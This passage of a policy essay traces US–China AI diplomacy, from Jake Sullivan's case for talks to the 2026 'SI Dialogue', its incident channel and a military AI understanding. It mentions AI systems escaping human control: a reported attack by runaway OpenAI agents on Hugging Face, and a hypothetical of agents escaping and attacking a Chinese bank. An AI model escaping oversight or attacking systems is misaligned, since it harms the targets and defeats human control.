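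Testing a rival's model could also help the inspectors' country copy it. Sullivan told PBS that American laboratories already complain of "distillation", in which Chinese companies run tests on a released American model and soon produce something close to it. A government might well refuse inspectors that kind of access to its best systems.

The second reason is dual use. The line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has long experience of policing it. But the same AI model may both speed up medical research and help someone kill people. Limiting the dangerous use can therefore deprive a country of some of the benefits, which makes rivals less willing to accept a limit.

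Third, arms control dealt mainly with threats between states, while AI talks also have to cover threats from terrorists and misaligned systems. Sullivan says this brings opportunities as well as difficulties, presumably because both governments want to avoid those threats.

The fourth reason is that private companies lead AI development in the United States. Governments created nuclear weapons and could negotiate about their own arsenals. Sullivan told PBS that with AI, the American government is "in the passenger seat". Any serious agreement would therefore have to involve several competing companies that are not part of the talks.

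Finally, nobody knows how far AI will go or how fast. Some experts expect a "normal" technology that takes decades to spread, while others expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a few years. Nuclear negotiators "basically knew" what they were dealing with, even as bombs got bigger and missiles got faster. Sullivan had raised the points about uncertainty and private companies in his October 2024 speech, as problems for American policy in general. A year later he applied them to diplomacy with China.

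Sullivan thinks this list shows why the work should start immediately, since the nuclear rules took years to devise and decades of diplomacy to maintain. A sceptic could also read it as five reasons to expect very little from talks. Sullivan would eventually like an international body for AI safety and alignment that includes companies and civil society. Such a body would go well beyond the dialogue he described in January 2024, although he still wants the United States and its allies to lead in setting wider standards.

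### How the case changes with the future of AI

Sullivan wrote *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026) with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing to build the most capable models. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and talks with China matter much more in some than in others.

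Talks with China on AI risk matter most in a world where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. Whoever builds superintelligence first could gain a lasting advantage, so both countries have a strong reason to rush, and both could lose control of what they build. Sullivan and Feldman say that managing risk with China "would move center stage" in this world. The two governments might agree to limit development until safety work caught up. But Sullivan and Feldman expect such an agreement to be fragile, because neither side would trust the other or be able to easily check compliance, and a side that cheated could gain enormously.

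If superintelligence were possible but easy to copy, a lead would be worth less, and terrorists or hostile states could soon have the technology too. Sullivan and Feldman think the US and China would then be more likely to agree on restraint because both would see the danger, though the agreement would still be hard to enforce. If AI progress levelled off, Sullivan and Feldman would worry less about loss of control and more about people misusing AI for biological, cyber or military attacks.

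The essay leaves open which world is most likely. It advises governments to choose a best guess and also prepare for the worlds where the stakes are highest, even if they seem improbable. This is a good reason to open talks early, since little is lost if AI disappoints and the talks could matter a great deal if it does not. It is a weaker reason to expect the talks to succeed because, according to the essay, an agreement would be fragile in the world where it is most desirable.

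### Talking to China while withholding chips

On the podcast, Sullivan summed up the competitive half of managed competition as "compete like hell". He told Labenz that China had placed malware in American infrastructure, was vastly expanding its military, and wanted to replace the United States as the leading power. He thought diplomacy could keep the rivalry in check, but that no "grand bargain" would settle it because the rivalry was "a chronic condition".

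Export controls belong to the competitive half, as the "high fence" around a "small yard" of sensitive technologies. They don't cover many of the chips used for games and ordinary electronics, and Sullivan opposes cutting off all trade with China. He sees no contradiction between talking to a rival and refusing to sell it something with military value, and he told Labenz that the United States never gave China its jet engines either.

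He also argues that keeping the controls narrow makes diplomacy easier. He told The Wire China that by holding back from wider restrictions, Washington showed that it could escalate but had chosen not to. He says this restraint kept China's response "quite manageable". Beijing restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In *The Tech High Ground* he writes that greater technological strength will also give Washington "more leverage to secure agreements on risk management". He gives no example of the controls producing such an agreement, and the Lima statement shows only that the two countries can reach one despite the controls.

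It is harder to say whether the controls still cover only a "small yard" of technologies. Labenz suggested to Sullivan that the policy had begun by denying China advanced weapons and now seemed to deny it much of the economic benefit of AI. Sullivan accepted that large language models had changed his team's thinking about "what exactly is inside the yard". He said the United States could not sell chips for hospitals and withhold them from the army, because Chinese technology companies have close ties to the military. He denied trying to keep AI doctors from Chinese patients and did not believe the controls would have that effect. But if medicine and war use the same chips, controls aimed at military uses will also restrict many civilian ones.

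Labenz also asked whether talks could work while each country hoped to dominate the other. Sullivan admitted that his answer would sound "a little evasive". He wanted the United States to stay ahead, to prevent any other country from gaining an overwhelming advantage, and to keep lines of communication open. He said anything more definite could wait until governments understood the technology better.

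He is clearer about safety at home. He argues that safety rules can help a country compete, because people adopt a technology more readily when they trust it. In both October 2024 and February 2026 he used the example of early railways, where common rules and better signals allowed trains to run faster.

### Harvard, October 2026

Sullivan spoke at Harvard's Institute of Politics on 5 October 2026, shortly after Trump and Xi met in Washington. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held a new AI dialogue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

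According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), Sullivan estimated America's lead in frontier AI at "somewhere in the order of six months or so". He attributed the lead largely to chips. He said China makes only about 4% as many as Nvidia, but smuggling and remote access to foreign computers bring its effective share closer to 40%. In March he had called the difference in computing power "night and day". By the new figures, the United States still leads, but smuggling and remote access have made its lead much smaller. With a lead of only six months, the United States could not pause on its own for long without letting China catch up, which makes Sullivan's case for a joint approach more pressing.

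He told the audience that the most important race might be "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which each country is so intent on winning that neither takes the necessary steps on safety. He also rejected Senator Ted Cruz's argument that any killer robots had better be American, saying he saw no difference between American and Chinese ones.

Sullivan did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", which presumably means slowing the most advanced AI development enough for safety work to keep up. Such an agreement would resemble the mutual restraint agreement that he and Feldman had considered in January and thought would be fragile. He still expected the two governments to negotiate eventually, and said they would not get through this period "without something happening in the way of diplomacy".

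## The case against the talks, and the evidence since 2025

American critics of AI talks with China mostly fear that the United States would give away its lead, its technology or its bargaining position. Sullivan says Chinese officials have a similar fear about what China would give away. President Trump's administration let the dialogue lapse in 2025. It restarted in 2026 after Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments. In September they agreed on a formal dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but they have not publicly explained how the warnings would work.

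### What the critics fear

Many people in Washington see AI as a race with a single winner. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the *Los Angeles Times* in May 2026 that this was why "almost no" American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. In theory, the first company to build artificial general intelligence could use it to design a better version, which would design a better one still, and competitors would never catch up. Anyone who believes this will think that even a short pause for negotiations could lose the race.

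This is a serious objection to a treaty that limits development, but a much weaker one to the talks held so far, which have not required anyone to slow down. The theory also gives a reason to talk, because a system that improves too fast for rivals to follow might improve too fast for its makers to control. Scott Kennedy, also of CSIS, doubts that China is running the same race. He told the newspaper that the Chinese see "multiple races", and that China concentrates on spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of its economy.

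Remler, the former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, does not believe that China fell behind by choice. He said the heads of its top laboratories openly complain about a shortage of computing power, and that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". The article that quotes him describes how Beijing could plead that it is behind to secure easier terms. It cites as precedents China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration, both of which Washington now thinks put American companies at a disadvantage. Some people at Anthropic, which has championed diplomacy, also worry that Beijing could use talks to constrain American industry. Remler doesn't reject talks, but he wants Washington to enter them with "clear-eyed expectations".

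One reply is to limit the talks to the most extreme risks, starting with how to test for them, as Singer (2026) proposes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety promises. Limiting the talks this way would give Beijing fewer openings to ask for concessions, but it would also limit what the talks could achieve.

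Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor he was not sure China was trustworthy and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. He has some grounds for worry. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, although it did not say that Beijing had endorsed them. But distillation requires access to a model's answers, which diplomats do not need to provide. Singer suggests that the two sides compare how they organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Neither side would share the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data, or specialist knowledge that could make a model more dangerous.

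The disagreement does not follow party lines. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor that the two most powerful countries need "some baseline relationship", but he wanted to see the details. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's approach.

Former officials, including Sullivan, also defend talks as a way to learn about Chinese AI and correct misperceptions. Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist, told the *Los Angeles Times* that many Americans in the field cannot believe China is not pursuing general intelligence, and wonder whether its focus on applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Chinese officials would be unlikely to reveal such a programme in a meeting, but American specialists could learn which dangers their counterparts test for and how well they understand those dangers.

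Beijing suspects that American proposals for limits are a trap, much as Americans suspect China. If both countries stopped at their present level, the one behind would stay behind. American officials have done little to allay Beijing's suspicion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best answer is probably to propose measures that bind both countries equally and don't change their relative positions, such as a promise to warn each other about accidents.

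### The lapse and the revival

Sullivan says he told the incoming Trump team that they "should really pick up that dialogue". He found their view "far more laissez-faire", and they did not seem particularly interested. This is Sullivan's recollection alone, but it is consistent with what followed, since no formal AI dialogue took place in 2025.

Mythos changed the administration's mind in the spring of 2026. Officials and people in the industry regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. After meeting the leaders of America's largest banks, Bessent advised colleagues that the government should review new models before release. The White House later reassured companies that any review would be voluntary.

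Chinese developers were likely to build models with similar abilities soon, so reviewing American models would solve only part of the problem. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, American and Chinese officials quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI. A senior American official told reporters that the channel's form was "yet to be determined". After the visit, Bessent said on CNBC that the two countries would discuss how to keep non-state actors from obtaining powerful models.

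Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of US–China trade talks. They led the AI discussion for their governments, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry calling the discussion the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. The headline omits that qualification, although the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024.

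Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold more AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months") reports that Bessent and He agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Interviewers asked him about a recent attack by runaway agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bessent blamed the management of OpenAI, the American company behind the agents, and said laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

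The two governments announced the agreement after Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House said the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and that the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese text is almost identical, but uses "AI" instead of "SI" and "in November" instead of "by November". Both texts also announce a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

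"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean the dialogue covers only systems far more capable than people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's announcement did not use it.

Bessent described the plan more fully in a speech on 10 November, a week before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". It also says that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes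 no commitment to slow AI development.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. It also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the summit that day, Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

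The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved whenever AI makes a military decision, and not to let it act autonomously in "major military actions". He considered this one of the trip's major achievements. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general, but not military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

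It is unclear whether the dialogue's planned November exchange took place. Neither Xinhua nor the report of Bessent's interview after the trip mentions a session. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri's (2026) commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the next exchange as set for November when it was published on 24 November. Bessent was in Shenzhen, so officials could have met without publicity, but there is no public list of participants, agenda or result to show what such a session achieved.

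### Does Beijing share the worry?

Sullivan believes that Xi and Wang accepted the need for cooperation in principle when they authorised the first talks, but felt much less urgency than the Americans. By May 2026 he thought their urgency had increased. Singer offers more concrete evidence from Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute that has developed its own tests for extreme risks. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's. This shows that some Chinese researchers take the dangers seriously, but it is weaker evidence about the officials who would have to negotiate.

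In Geneva, the Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI and found the Chinese uninterested. The two governments have since partly switched roles. Xi stressed human control in both Washington and Shenzhen, while *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. American negotiators can therefore no longer assume that Beijing is the side that needs persuading.

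Xi still gives up little by saying these things, and China's treatment of its own models would be better evidence of concern. Chinese developers have published the weights of their models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can run these models, including the non-state groups that Bessent wants to keep away from such systems. Stopping a company from releasing the weights of a dangerous model would show real concern, because China would be giving up some influence and business abroad.

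### Talking while restricting chips

Export controls have not prevented talks. On 12 November, a *China Daily* editorial accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while limiting technology exports. Four days later, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Trump and Xi still met on 19 November, and Xi called for more coordination on AI.

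But 2026 is not a clean test, because Washington had also relaxed some controls. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina project, describes easier rules for certain AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, as part of a wider reduction in tensions. China suspended controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Beijing may have been more willing to discuss AI because relations were improving generally. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few.

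No public evidence shows that Washington loosened chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises, the kind of concession critics fear from the AI dialogue. But Bessent and He also negotiate over tariffs, which could tempt either side to trade one issue for another. The Board of Trade that the two countries set up after the May summit seems to exclude AI and advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. That makes such a deal less likely, but the board is only one part of the trade talks.

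### Can promises matter without inspections?

The incident channel could be useful even if neither country can inspect the other's models. Suppose an American company's agents escape control and attack a Chinese bank. Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack, and retaliate. A quick message saying it was an accident, with technical details to help the bank stop it, could prevent that. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe the message, but they could check some of the details against what they saw on their own networks.

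For a warning channel to work, officials need to know when to use it and whom to contact. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government might also stay silent to avoid admitting that one of its companies had lost control of a model. Abiri points out that a warning system only helps after something has gone wrong, and wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful AI system.

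Bessent's military understanding is much harder to check. It covers more than nuclear weapons, the only subject of the Lima commitment, but the word "major" is undefined. It is also less well documented in public, because its main source is an American minister's television interview. The understanding is a statement of intent, and no public evidence shows that it has changed how either military uses AI.

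### What the new dialogue owes to the old one

| | Talks arranged through Sullivan's channel | SI Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | White House and State Department officials; a Chinese foreign ministry department head | Treasury Secretary Bessent; Vice Premier He |
| Wider setting | Sullivan's meetings with Wang | Trade consultations |
| Subject at launch | Risk in the American text, AI in general in the Chinese texts | Risks and benefits in both texts |
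| Emergency contact | None announced | Incident channel announced, no published procedure |

The new leaders are much more senior than the mid-level officials who met in Geneva, and can take a proposal to their presidents quickly. But the dialogue now depends partly on the trade relationship. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Beijing cut military communications over an unrelated dispute in 2022, and a new trade fight could interrupt the AI talks too.

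The new dialogue kept direct talks about AI risk between the two competing governments and added an explicit interest in comparing tests before models are released. Like the Geneva talks, it has produced no agreement to slow development.

The revival cannot be credited to Sullivan's channel. By Sullivan's own account, the Trump team ignored his advice and changed their minds because of Mythos. Bessent and He then negotiated the dialogue through a different set of officials. It is less clear whether Sullivan's channel contributed to the incident channel, because the *Los Angeles Times* says Xi and Wang already seemed convinced at Woodside that the two governments needed a "red phone for AI". Neither government's account of that summit mentions one. Sullivan and Wang may have discussed the idea, but no public document connects their discussions to the channel agreed in 2026.
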